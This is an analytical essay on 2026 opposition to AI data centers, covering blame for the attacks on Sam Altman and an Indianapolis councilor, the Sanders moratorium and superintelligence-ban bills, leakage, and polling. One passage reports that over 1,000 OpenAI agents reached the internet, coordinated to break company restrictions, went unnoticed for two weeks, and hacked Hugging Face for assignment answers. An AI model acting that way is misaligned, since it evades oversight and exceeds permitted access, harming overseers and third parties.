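In April 2026, a few days after the attack on Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences", according to Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better'*. He criticized both the doomers and the enthusiasts who promise everyone a beach house and time to paint watercolors.

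Lehane's colleague Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI on making AI follow human values, wrote that it was bad for public debate to "lump all AI critics together as 'doomers'". Duffy reported in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that Wolfe softened his criticism after reading Lehane's full remarks. Lehane had also acknowledged that people had legitimate reasons to ask questions.

If doomers had caused the backlash, fear of extinction should be prominent in it. Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, described a much broader backlash that had been building for years, including anger about automation, the environment, and AI in warfare, as well as lawsuits that blame chatbots for deaths. Nolan also reported that local resistance blocked or delayed 20 data center projects worth $98 billion between April and June 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares didn't publish *If Anyone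 Builds It, Everyone Dies* until that September, although campaigners had already been warning of extinction for years.

By August 2026 opposition to data centers was useful even to politicians with no connection to AI safety. Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate for governor of Wisconsin and a close ally of Trump, ran advertisements attacking his opponent for suggesting that the state could become an AI data hub, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI was meanwhile trying to convince state and local officials that data centers bring economic benefits. That argument makes sense if people think their town is getting a bad deal, but it wouldn't reassure anyone who fears that AI will kill them.

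### Posts from abroad

Some trade associations and pro-AI groups say accounts linked to China are stirring up hostility to data centers on social media. Their examples in Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* included May 2026 posts from accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland. They also cited "Indiana Life", a Facebook page with 44,000 followers that is run from Bangladesh and repeatedly warns that data centers will harm Indiana. The groups admitted they couldn't say precisely how many posts came from China or its proxies.

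Chinese influence could explain the backlash only if the Chinese government were behind many of the posts and large numbers of Americans saw them and changed their minds. None of the accounts in the examples was in China. Somebody in Bangladesh could be running a page about Indiana just to earn advertising money. Even if all 44,000 of the page's followers lived in Indiana, they would be less than 1% of its population. Gallup had already found heavy opposition in March, two months before the posts the groups cited, though there may have been earlier posts.

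Research on Russian accounts in the 2016 election is another reason for doubt. In 2023 Gregory Eady and colleagues reported that 1% of the American Twitter users they studied accounted for 70% of exposure to those accounts. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's attitudes or votes.

Some of the posts also repeated American reporting. One drew on a New York Times story about water problems near a Meta data center in Georgia. If that story is right, the residents have a good complaint regardless of who repeats it.

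Elena Schlossberg, who campaigns against data centers in Northern Virginia, told Axios that she knows the opposition is organic because people all over the country ask for help. Tim Donaghy of Greenpeace USA called the accusation "lazy and insulting". The investor Paul Graham argued that a government as organized as China's is presumably already funding the opposition. Zvi Mowshowitz replied that governments miss good opportunities all the time, and that China would be risking exposure to help a movement that doesn't need its money.

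Chinese accounts may be amplifying the opposition. One industry-aligned group has asked the chairs of Congress's intelligence committees to investigate, and the committees could find evidence that outsiders can't see. But amplification doesn't explain why voters in dozens of towns turned against data centers.

### The companies' own predictions

Critics of the industry say AI companies themselves frightened people. Sen. Chris Murphy of Connecticut said the industry had been promising to destroy jobs and that "it feels like people are just believing them". Gizmodo described the warnings as partly a sales tactic.

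The companies' leaders have made alarming statements. In 2015, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" (quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*). Elon Musk said in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon". More recent warnings have often been about work. Amodei warned about entry-level office jobs, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, later predicted that AI would automate most office tasks within 18 months.

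These predictions about jobs fit the timing better than the donors' money does. Nolan cited a Gallup poll in which the share of young people who felt angry about AI rose from 22% to 31% in the year to spring 2026. Gallup attributed the change to fears about entry-level jobs. Platformer (2026) called economic fear a primary anxiety behind opposition to data centers, though there was no AI jobs crisis at the time. If people were worried about losses that hadn't shown up in the unemployment figures, forecasts could be part of the reason.

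Mowshowitz thinks company leaders' messaging mattered little. He argues that hardly anyone knows who Amodei is, and that people fear for their jobs because they can see what AI does. He also thinks executives give their warnings because they believe them, not as marketing.

He is probably right that few people recognize the speakers. Nolan wrote that most people outside the main technology hubs would name OpenAI if they could name an AI company at all. But people can hear a forecast without knowing who made it. For example, a worker whose employer blames layoffs on AI has heard the same message from someone she knows. His argument that people are reacting to AI itself is stronger but hard to test, because the forecasts and the products reached the public at about the same time.

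Company leaders have a much larger audience than the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map, so they probably did more to make people wary of AI. But their influence doesn't explain why opposition to data centers rose between Annenberg's two surveys in 2026 while views of AI hardly changed.

### The attacks of April 2026

Early on April 6, 2026, somebody fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a member of the Indianapolis City-County Council, while he and his eight-year-old son were inside. Neither reported injuries. A note at the door read "No Data Centers". Five days earlier, a city commission had voted to rezone land in Gibson's district for a $500 million data center. *A councilmember backed a data center project* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he wasn't on the commission but had supported its decision. He kept supporting the project after the shooting (Axios, *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands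 by data center after shooting*, 2026). Police described the shooting as isolated and targeted, and had not identified a suspect when CBS News covered it that month.

On April 10 a man threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco, setting fire to a gate but injuring nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where security staff said he had threatened to burn down the building and kill people inside. He was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman, according to court papers and officials cited by Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*.

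Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson (Newsday, 2026). He also faces federal charges. In June, police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel, in case he had help (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). His lawyer said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was receiving treatment. The court then scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19 (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). As of the July hearing, no trial had tested the prosecution's account of his motives.

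Two days after the firebombing, somebody fired a gun near Altman's home, and police arrested two more people. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* described this as a second attack on him, but OpenAI said it was unrelated. Axios also found no clear trend of AI-related violence.

### Blame after the attacks

White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote that doomers should "take a serious look at what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post report. Others replied that AI executives had given similar warnings. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, criticized "incendiary rhetoric" without saying which side she meant.

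Altman asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric", but wrote in the same post that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified". Platformer found his call for calm hollow after a decade of warnings. It argued that people are much less likely to turn to violence if they think they can control AI companies through votes and laws. It also said that OpenAI had lobbied against such laws in California and Europe. The criticism is fair, but there is no evidence that stricter laws would have prevented either attack.

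AI safety campaigners condemned the firebombing immediately. The Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" (*FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home*, 2026). PauseAI and Stop AI, two groups that want to halt the development of advanced AI, both said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member (Goldman, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026).

He had used both groups' online forums, however. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he posted 34 messages on the group's public server over about two years. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about an ambiguous one. According to CNN, Stop AI said he asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when the answer was yes. The group had removed its co-founders after they made "provocative statements regarding violence"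 the previous year.

PauseAI argued that peaceful movements make violence less likely, because without them frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. This is plausible, but PauseAI's only evidence was a general appeal to history. If Moreno-Gama is guilty, the rules on two forums kept violent talk off those forums but did not prevent an attack.

In Indianapolis, a neighborhood group residents formed to oppose the data center also condemned the shooting. "We will not allow violence to define this movement," it said in a statement quoted by Mirror Indy (2026). That same month, organizers with the Black Church Coalition warned Gibson and other councilors to expect a fight at the next election, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026).

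### What research on rhetoric and violence supports

Researchers know more about the effects of hostile speech than about those of frightening forecasts. In survey experiments published in 2014, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe found that violent metaphors, such as a politician's promise to "fight", increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities but had little effect on most other people. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied actual attacks on refugees in Germany. When anti-refugee posts were common on Facebook, attacks rose more in towns where more people used it, and this pattern largely disappeared during internet and Facebook outages.

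These studies support the idea that hostile speech about people can contribute to violence, probably by affecting a small number of people already inclined to it. They don't show that a warning about a technology has the same effect. A warning that AI may cause human extinction doesn't necessarily express hatred of anyone, but it could give a listener a motive for violence, as could a warning that a data center will poison a neighborhood.

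Surveys of support for violence also don't reliably predict what people will do. The Washington Post reported that the political scientist Robert Pape has tracked a growing number of Americans who tolerate violence against officials or corporations. But Sean Westwood and colleagues showed in 2022 that surveys can greatly overstate such support when questions are vague or respondents aren't paying attention.

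The Altman case has other possible causes besides warnings about AI. If the defense is right, Moreno-Gama was psychotic at the time. Duffy reported that Moreno-Gama had also talked online about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man charged with killing a health insurance executive in 2024. That killing had nothing to do with AI, but it may have given him the idea of attacking an executive. Nobody can know whether he would have acted without the warnings of extinction, or whether another fear would have replaced them.

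### Why two attacks can't settle it

Each kind of argument appears to be connected to one attack, and two attacks are far too few to show which kind is more dangerous. Suppose that equal numbers of people feared extinction and objected to local data centers, and that attacks happened independently at some fixed rate in each group. With one attack from each group, a standard 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from about 1/78 to 78, which is consistent with either group being dozens of times more dangerous than the other.

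The groups also differ in size. Annenberg's summer figure of 61% opposition to a local data center works out to roughly 160 million American adults. Nobody has a good count of the people who seriously fear extinction. Some people belong to both groups, and the Indianapolis shooter might be one of them, since someone afraid of superintelligence could also have written "No Data Centers".

Counting threats as well as attacks would give more cases, but the available count doesn't separate superintelligence claims from local complaints. The Bridging Divides Initiative at Princeton University recorded at least six cases in the year to April 2026 in which people threatened or harassed local officials over AI policies or data centers. It counted only threats against local officials, not those against companies. In November 2025, for example, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to shelter in place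 after a man threatened to attack staff there.

### True warnings, false claims and incitement

Suppose an engineer finds a crack in a dam and warns the town below, and a frightened resident attacks the dam's owner. The engineer isn't to blame for the attack, because people needed to know about the crack and staying silent could have cost lives. If she had invented the crack, she would share some of the blame, even if she never wanted anyone to get hurt. If she had said that somebody should kill the owner, she would be much more responsible, even if the crack was real.

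American law protects most of this speech. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government generally cannot punish people for advocating violence unless they intend to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. Moral responsibility can extend further, since someone who spreads a false accusation may have done wrong without breaking any law on incitement.

By this standard, people who say AI could cause extinction are not responsible for the firebombing, because the possibility has serious support and they didn't call for violence. The same is true of someone in Memphis who complains about unpermitted turbines. People who say extinction is certain go beyond the evidence, and they bear some responsibility if that false certainty makes a listener desperate. A resident who accuses a council member, without evidence, of taking bribes adds a different danger, because the accusation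 directs anger at an identifiable neighbor. The social media users who called the attack on Altman "justified" came closest to encouraging another attack.

Krishnan's word "incite" therefore doesn't fit campaigners who warned of the danger and rejected violence. Executives who gave the same warnings didn't incite anyone either, but they have a responsibility that outside critics don't, because they can reduce the danger as well as describe it.

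People can also have a duty to take precautions even if they aren't to blame for what has already happened. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on risks from advanced AI, told The Washington Post that it was wrong to blame the AI safety community for the attacks. But he said that people can misinterpret arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, and that preventing radicalization had to be "an active, ongoing effort".

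## Would fewer data centers make advanced AI safer?

Blocking data centers one town or one state at a time would probably do very little to make advanced AI safer. A national halt could slow AI development a great deal, especially if it also blocked exports of American chips, but Congress isn't close to passing one. The case for AI safety campaigners to join the local fights is therefore mainly political, and they disagree about whether it's worth doing.

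### The two bills

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate on March 25, 2026. Of the 16 findings at the start of the bill, 15 are about AI and robots in general. They include Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out" and Dario Amodei's warning that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power". Most of the other warnings are about jobs. The only data center mentioned in the findings is Meta's in Louisiana, and water isn't mentioned at all.

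Under the halt, companies could not build AI data centers or upgrade existing ones, and they would have to stop work already under way. The definition of an AI data center covers any site that a company uses to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with densely packed or liquid-cooled computers. Existing data centers could keep running, so companies could still train models in them.

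To lift the halt, Congress would have to pass laws that meet all of these conditions:

- The federal government approves AI products before their release, so that they don't threaten workers, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Government policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public shares in the industry's wealth.
- Any later data center raises nobody's bills, does no environmental harm, gets no subsidy, creates union jobs and has the consent of the communities it affects.

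A deal on electricity prices alone would therefore not be enough. But a later Congress could repeal the act without meeting any of the conditions. The safety condition is also limited to products that a company releases, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it for its own research without any review. Forecasts of rapid self-improvement are mostly about that kind of internal use.

In September 2026 Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill aimed at the technology itself. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching people is a much lower bar than the usual meaning of the word.

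The bill would also ban AI with any of six "precursor" traits, even if a company only used it internally. One trait is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the sponsors themselves had described today's models as able to automate research, so the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies already have. Reason is right, and the bill would therefore ban more than its name suggests.

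The sponsors' case for this bill relies more on recent events than on predictions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet by themselves, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to an assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

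| | Data center moratorium | Superintelligence ban |
|---|---|---|
| What it stops | Building and upgrading AI data centers | Superintelligence permanently, and other advanced AI development for a time |
| What could continue | Training on computers that are already running | Building data centers |
| What would end the pause | Laws on safety, jobs, bills, the environment and local consent | Safety rules from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
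| Other countries | No exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws | International agreements and export controls |

Neither the moratorium nor the superintelligence ban is likely to pass for now. Sanders was the moratorium's only Senate sponsor, according to LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, and LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026) lists 15 sponsors, all Democrats. Both versions were still in committee at the end of August. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the ban was also unlikely to pass, though some employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same danger, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*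 (2026).

Bills that haven't passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. For the next Congress, Casar wants a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, and Reason reports that he hopes some Republicans will support it.

### The case for an alliance

An AI company needs researchers, data, algorithms and a huge number of chips. Researchers can move and algorithms are easy to copy, but a data center with a gigawatt of chips needs land, power lines and permits. Computing power is therefore the one input that ordinary people can block. *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight*, an article in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, describes a moratorium as "the only leverage we have" to bring AI under democratic control.

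A halt on data centers can give lawmakers leverage over AI companies even if it barely slows AI. A company that loses money every month it waits for permits might accept a law on safety testing in return for them. A state legislature could offer that trade by making the testing law a condition of lifting a statewide pause, but a town can't, because it has no power to regulate AI models.

The moratorium's sponsors also told reporters that a delay would give Congress the time it needed to write strong federal rules, Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. Sanders's office described the aim as giving democracy "a chance to catch up". If legislators and safety researchers keep working at the same speed while AI slows down, they will have done more by the time a dangerous system arrives, but the delay is worth much less if nobody uses it for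 that work.

Some campaigners also think that a large movement needs something people can see. They have often tried to persuade officials and AI companies from the inside, but some of their gains didn't last. President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report on their models. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how climate campaigners made a distant, global danger easier to grasp by connecting it with immediate ones such as traffic pollution. Data centers could make the dangers of AI easier to grasp in the same way. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that his group welcomes people with any concern about AI if they agree with its proposed solutions.

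The Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for climate activism, has put half its money into local groups fighting data centers, according to BriefTea's *US data center projects worth $200 billion stalled*. Its head, Philip Eubanks, and the film director Adam McKay say that communities are winning these fights and that other funders should help. The fund can count a local victory as a success if it prevents a new gas plant, but that victory is worth less to a safety campaigner if the same computers end up in another state.

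### How much have local opponents stopped?

Opponents of moratoria expect blocked data centers to be built elsewhere. Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums* says, "If one state doesn't build data centers, another will." If that happens with every blocked project, moratoria change where the computers are but not how many there are.

The published counts of affected projects are large. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) and *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (TechSpot, 2026) report Data Center Watch's figures for the first half of 2026. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives the estimate for the third quarter.

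| Quarter of 2026 | Projects | Planned investment | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Second | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Third | Not given | $64 billion | Halted |

The first-quarter total matched that for all of 2025, and by then 833 local groups were active in 49 states. The $198 billion for the first half of the year equals about 60% of what large technology firms and AI startups were on course to invest in those six months. Taken at face value, that would mean opponents have stopped more than a third of everything companies wanted to build.

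The announced value of blocked data center projects almost certainly overstates how much local opposition has reduced investment. A project's announced value covers several years of spending, so it isn't comparable with six months of investment. Some developers also propose more sites than they expect to use, and some of the blocked projects might never have found customers or power. A delayed project may still open. The Saline Township data center would have counted as blocked in September 2025, a month before a settlement let it go ahead.

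Dollar figures are also a poor guide to computing power. A gigawatt of data center capacity costs very roughly $10 billion without chips and $50 billion with them, so the $64 billion for the third quarter could mean more than 6 gigawatts or not much more than 1, depending on whether the developers included chips.

These totals don't show how many projects moved. The University of Michigan's move to the next town is a clear case of leakage, but one case can't establish a rate. The industry's total investment rose by 62% in 2026, so local opposition hasn't stopped it from growing. Investment might have grown faster without the opposition, but nobody has a good estimate of the difference.

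### Can companies buy their way around opposition?

Companies usually have enough money to overcome a local obstacle. In the University of Virginia's survey, people who didn't support a local data center said a median rebate of $10,000 would change their minds. Richland Parish has about 20,000 residents, so paying each of them that much would cost $200 million, or 0.4% of Meta's planned $50 billion investment. Real residents might well refuse, but some town would probably accept, since the money would make it rich.

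Masley thinks the big AI companies mostly go elsewhere rather than fight local opponents. He says data centers for training mainly need power and empty land, and that America would have plenty of both even if most states banned the centers. But the lawsuits in Michigan and Texas are evidence that developers sometimes fight.

Money is less useful for avoiding delays. Few sites will get a grid connection next year, and a developer who loses one may have to wait several years for another. Leakage also depends on developers having somewhere else to build. Moving a project is easy when only one state has a pause, but it would be much harder if 25 did. The cancellations of late 2026 might be an early sign of that difficulty, but investment was still growing too fast to suggest that companies were running out of places to build.

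Companies could also build abroad. Mowshowitz points out that they have already cited the shortage of sites at home to justify putting large numbers of chips in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. He thinks this is much worse than building in America and could raise the risk of an existential catastrophe, since American law would have less control over the chips. But the Gulf isn't a guaranteed alternative. *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, April 2026) argued that events in the Emirates and the vote for a moratorium in Maine's House of Representatives had both undercut companies' assumptions about where they could build.

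To limit leakage abroad, the moratorium bill would ban exports of AI hardware to any country without laws comparable to the ones Congress would have to pass to lift the halt. Few if any countries have such laws, so the bill would at first block nearly all exports of AI chips. But China also makes its own chips, which the bill wouldn't affect.

### How much delay would a halt cause?

Arvind Narayanan estimates that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, according to Masley. The estimate assumes that none of the blocked data centers moves to another state, so the true delay would be shorter.

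A simple model helps to show what the estimate depends on. Suppose that the computing power available for AI is multiplied by *g* every year, that AI progress depends only on computing power, and that a ban removes a fraction *f* of the total. The industry then reaches any given level late by

delay in years = ln(1/(1 − *f*)) / ln *g*

If computing power triples every year, *g* is 3.

| Share of computing power removed | Delay |
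|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 hours |
| 1% | 3 days |
| 10% | 5 weeks |
| 50% | 7 to 8 months |

Narayanan's range corresponds to a ban that removes roughly 0.1% of computing power. That percentage seems reasonable for many states but too low for Texas, where a ban that removed 10% would delay the industry by about five weeks if none of that computing power moved elsewhere. The model's estimated delays are probably too long, because companies would keep improving their algorithms and would save scarce chips for their most important work.

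A national halt is different because it would stop growth altogether. If nobody could add or upgrade computers in the United States, which hosts most of the world's AI computing power, progress there would have to come from better algorithms and better use of existing chips. A two-year halt could delay AI developers by many months. Masley therefore makes an exception for a national moratorium with strict export controls, which he thinks might be part of good AI policy. Without such a policy, he expects the backlash to have many disadvantages for safety and almost no benefits.

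### Training and everyday use

Delay also matters more at some data centers than at others. Masley estimates that developers train frontier models, the most capable ones, at perhaps a dozen campuses, and he knows of none that opponents have blocked. Most other AI data centers run finished models for customers. Blocking those makes AI slower and more expensive for the public, but the training he worries about continues. He considers that a bad trade, because people would have less firsthand experience of what AI can do while the models kept improving.

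However, the line between training and use is becoming less clear. OpenAI's agents now do a substantial share of its research tasks, and they run on chips that could otherwise serve customers. If automated research is the main route to superintelligence, a shortage of those chips would slow progress toward it too. Companies also pay for training partly with customer revenue. But a company short of chips could raise prices for customers before it cut its own research, so the public would probably feel most of the early effects.

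A few enormous campuses also make AI easier to regulate, because governments can find them. Masley points out that they give off a huge amount of heat. If local opposition pushed companies to spread training across many smaller buildings, inspectors would have a harder time locating the most advanced models.

### Halts that could end without a safety rule

New York's data center pause could end without making AI any safer. Before it ends, state officials must finish a study of energy demand, water and utility costs, according to Forkast. A developer could meet every resulting standard and still train any model.

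The data center halts that have passed don't require anything of AI models, and the federal bill that would is stuck in committee. Local opponents also have no reason to hold out for a safety law once a developer has agreed to quieter fans and lower utility bills. This is a serious problem for the argument that delaying data centers gives people more time to make AI safe. Campaigners would need to get a condition about AI models into a state bill before it passed, while legislators still needed their support.

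A badly designed halt could leave AI development less controlled. If chip factories kept producing while construction stopped, companies could stockpile chips and install them all when the halt ended. Several years of growth might then happen in a few months, giving regulators less time to react. A state pause does not reduce this danger, but the federal bill does, because a ban on both construction and most exports would leave chipmakers with few customers.

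Masley also thinks voters would currently see a candidate who wants to ban data centers as tougher on AI than one who wants strict rules for AI companies, even though a ban leaves the most dangerous work alone. He worries that backing a moratorium may satisfy voters who want something done about AI, and that a later bill on AI models might then seem unnecessary. He is unsure about this, and says the public might get both a moratorium and rules for AI models.

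### Party politics

Campaigners who want laws on advanced AI need votes from both parties, so they worry about looking partisan. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses climate change as a warning. Climate campaigners also appealed to everyone's interest in survival, but industries that stood to lose money worked to make the issue look left-wing, and activists helped them by campaigning on many unrelated causes. The essay recommends that people working on AI safety take political positions only where their central aim requires it.

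A data center moratorium is hard to place on either side of that boundary. The essay counts government control of computing power as a necessary position, and a national halt would be an extreme version of it, but a campaign about a town's water supply would not qualify.

One reader replied that the movement's mistake was avoiding the left. He thought safety-minded people who had joined a left-wing movement would have been more suspicious of commercial motives, and fewer of them would have gone to work for AI companies. The essayist answered that many on the left think AI is a scam, which is nearly the opposite of thinking it could end the world, and that Republicans will hold power until at least 2028.

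The moratorium bill would probably make AI safety look more partisan, since no Republican had sponsored it by the end of August. Local opposition to data centers carries less of that risk because most Republicans also oppose having one in their community, and Axios reported that Sanders and the Trump ally Steve Bannon have both taken up the cause. Someone who spoke at county meetings and stayed away from the federal bill might meet more conservatives than at most AI safety events.

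### The cost of false claims

Masley cares most about honesty. AI safety campaigners ask people to believe something that sounds like science fiction, so they depend on a reputation for accuracy. If they repeat a false statistic about water because it is useful, listeners have good reason to doubt their claims about superintelligence. He also thinks bad statistics attract supporters who don't check claims. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI safety, told Transformer something similar, using water as his example of a subject on which the two sides struggle to agree.

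This is a good reason to avoid false claims but a weaker reason to avoid the alliance. A campaigner can object to unpermitted turbines in Memphis or to a secret contract without mentioning water. Masley doesn't want to shun local opponents, and he knows of no AI safety group that promotes the bad statistics. But campaigners who join the alliance may become unwelcome if they keep correcting their allies' figures, and they will seem to agree with those figures if they keep quiet.

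Cathy Rogers, who studies protest movements at the research group Social Change Lab, thinks experts underestimate how well the public can handle complicated subjects. But the policy researcher Anton Leicht predicted in 2025 that oversimplified messages would probably take over a popular movement, and that it would end up promoting misguided policies. The data center campaigns since then have had mostly local aims, which fits his prediction fairly well, although AI safety campaigners have had little influence over most of the campaigns.

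Masley and Mowshowitz also stay out because they think more data centers in America would be good. Mowshowitz considers the chips extremely valuable and the physical problems solvable. He respects people who support the backlash because they fear extinction, but thinks they are wrong even given that fear, since construction would move abroad instead of shrinking. Masley believes residents who knew all the drawbacks and benefits would usually say yes to a data center. Campaigners who are less enthusiastic about data centers could share both men's doubts about local bans and still support a national halt.

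The two causes overlap most in Memphis and Southaven. Residents there have one of the best-supported complaints in the country, and xAI trains frontier models at its data centers there. If a court ordered xAI to shut down turbines it ran without permits, the company might lose training time that it couldn't quickly replace elsewhere. Whether this made AI safer would depend partly on whether xAI was ahead of its rivals. By the logic of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, the delay would help if xAI were behind, but could do harm if it were ahead, because its rivals would then be closer to catching up.

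## Which messages change minds?

Promises about bills and water seem to win more support for data centers than talk of AI's benefits does. But most of that evidence comes from organizations with a stake in the result, and many of their most quotable figures don't measure whether people changed their minds. In experiments, warnings about AI itself have shifted opinion only slightly. None of these studies compared how a warning about superintelligence and a local complaint affect people's views of a data center.

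The best way to test a message is to show it to a randomly chosen part of a sample, show the rest nothing or something unrelated, and ask everyone the same question. Because the groups are chosen at random, a large difference between their answers is probably due to the message.

### "More supportive" doesn't mean more support

The Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) surveyed 1,010 registered voters in May 2026. It told them that modern data centers recycle water much as car washes do, and that many reuse the same water for up to ten years. When asked whether knowing this changed their view, 37% said they were more supportive and 6% less supportive, so the center reported that support "swings by a net +31 points".

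The 31-point difference between the 37% who became more favorable and the 6% who became less favorable doesn't measure the change in support, which may not have risen at all. Earlier in the survey, 29% of voters had a favorable view of data centers and 48% had an unfavorable one. The 37% includes any supporter who now likes them slightly more and any opponent who is a little less angry but would still vote no. The share with a favorable view afterwards could be anywhere from 23%, if the 6% had all given up a favorable view and nobody else had changed sides, to 66%, if the 37% had all switched to a favorable view and nobody had given one up.

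People are also bad at reporting how their opinions have changed. In 2021 the political scientists Matthew Graham and Alexander Coppock showed that when surveys ask people how their attitude has changed, they often report the attitude itself. Someone who has always liked data centers may answer "much more supportive" to say that she likes them.

The Rainey Center's other results are similar. It tested eight arguments for data centers, and all had net scores between +24 and +37, including the argument that data centers make it cheap to stream television. But voters' answers barely changed when it asked the same question before and after a series of questions about AI and jobs, which included three rebuttals of the fear that AI destroys jobs. The share of voters who were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its opportunities was 57% before the series and 59% after it.

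An earlier Rainey Center survey used the same message about water, and 33% became more supportive while 13% became less so. The center takes the rise from that net +20 to +31 in the later survey as evidence that education is becoming more powerful. Over the same spring, however, voters in its surveys moved away from data centers when asked to choose between local concerns and easier construction. Those who would put local concerns about water and electricity first, even if companies then built more data centers abroad, outnumbered those who would make building easier at home by 10 points in February and 20 points in May.

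The highest-scoring argument is also partly inaccurate. Voters were told that people had spread lies about data centers, and that new data centers "bring their own power instead of drawing from the grid". Some do, but Meta's data center in Louisiana will get its power from Entergy, and the charges in PJM's auctions come from data centers that expect to use the grid. A developer who repeated the claim about power at a hearing could expect someone to correct it.

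### Promises and comparisons

Milltown Partners, a consultancy that advises leading AI labs, tested messages and pledges for its report *Behind the Backlash* (2026), which drew on its May survey of registered voters. The most effective message was about affordability, according to *Data Centre Game Plan* (2026), a guide for developers by the Canadian consultancy StrategyCorp. The message was that data centers could save families money through local taxes, commitments to hold down utility costs, and investment in energy infrastructure. Support rose by 11.4 points, more than after messages about AI's benefits, the local economy or international competition in AI.

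An 11-point gain would be very large for a single message. StrategyCorp doesn't explain what Milltown compared to get that figure, so the messages' ranking is probably more reliable than the size of the gain.

Milltown also asked which statements about water voters found convincing.

| Statement about water | Found it convincing |
|---|---|
| The data center cools itself with reclaimed wastewater | 64% |
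| It recycles the same water in a closed loop | 61% |
| It uses less than 1% of the water used on irrigated corn | 45% |
| It uses less than half as much as a golf course | 44% |
| An hour on a PlayStation compared with 200 AI prompts | 27% |

These percentages don't measure changes in support either, but they suggest that people prefer a promise to a comparison. StrategyCorp thinks voters hear comparisons as an attempt to change the subject. A simpler explanation is also that a closed loop changes how much water the town would lose and a comparison with corn does not, so people worried about their wells have good reason to care more about the closed loop.

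In another randomized test, comparisons to familiar things also had little effect on opposition to data centers. *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) describes a survey YouGov ran for the California Institute of Technology in December 2025. All 2,247 registered voters read that a Microsoft data center in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water in a month, and about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A random third also read that this was enough water for 17 Olympic swimming pools or 7 golf courses. Another third also read that the electricity would supply 100,000 homes or a new aluminum smelter. More than 60% opposed a local data center whichever version they read, and more than a quarter were unsure.

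With about 750 people in each group, the survey could easily have missed a difference of less than five points. It also wasn't really a test of reassurance, because a comparison might have calmed some readers and alarmed others. Seven golf courses may sound modest, for example, but 100,000 homes sounds enormous.

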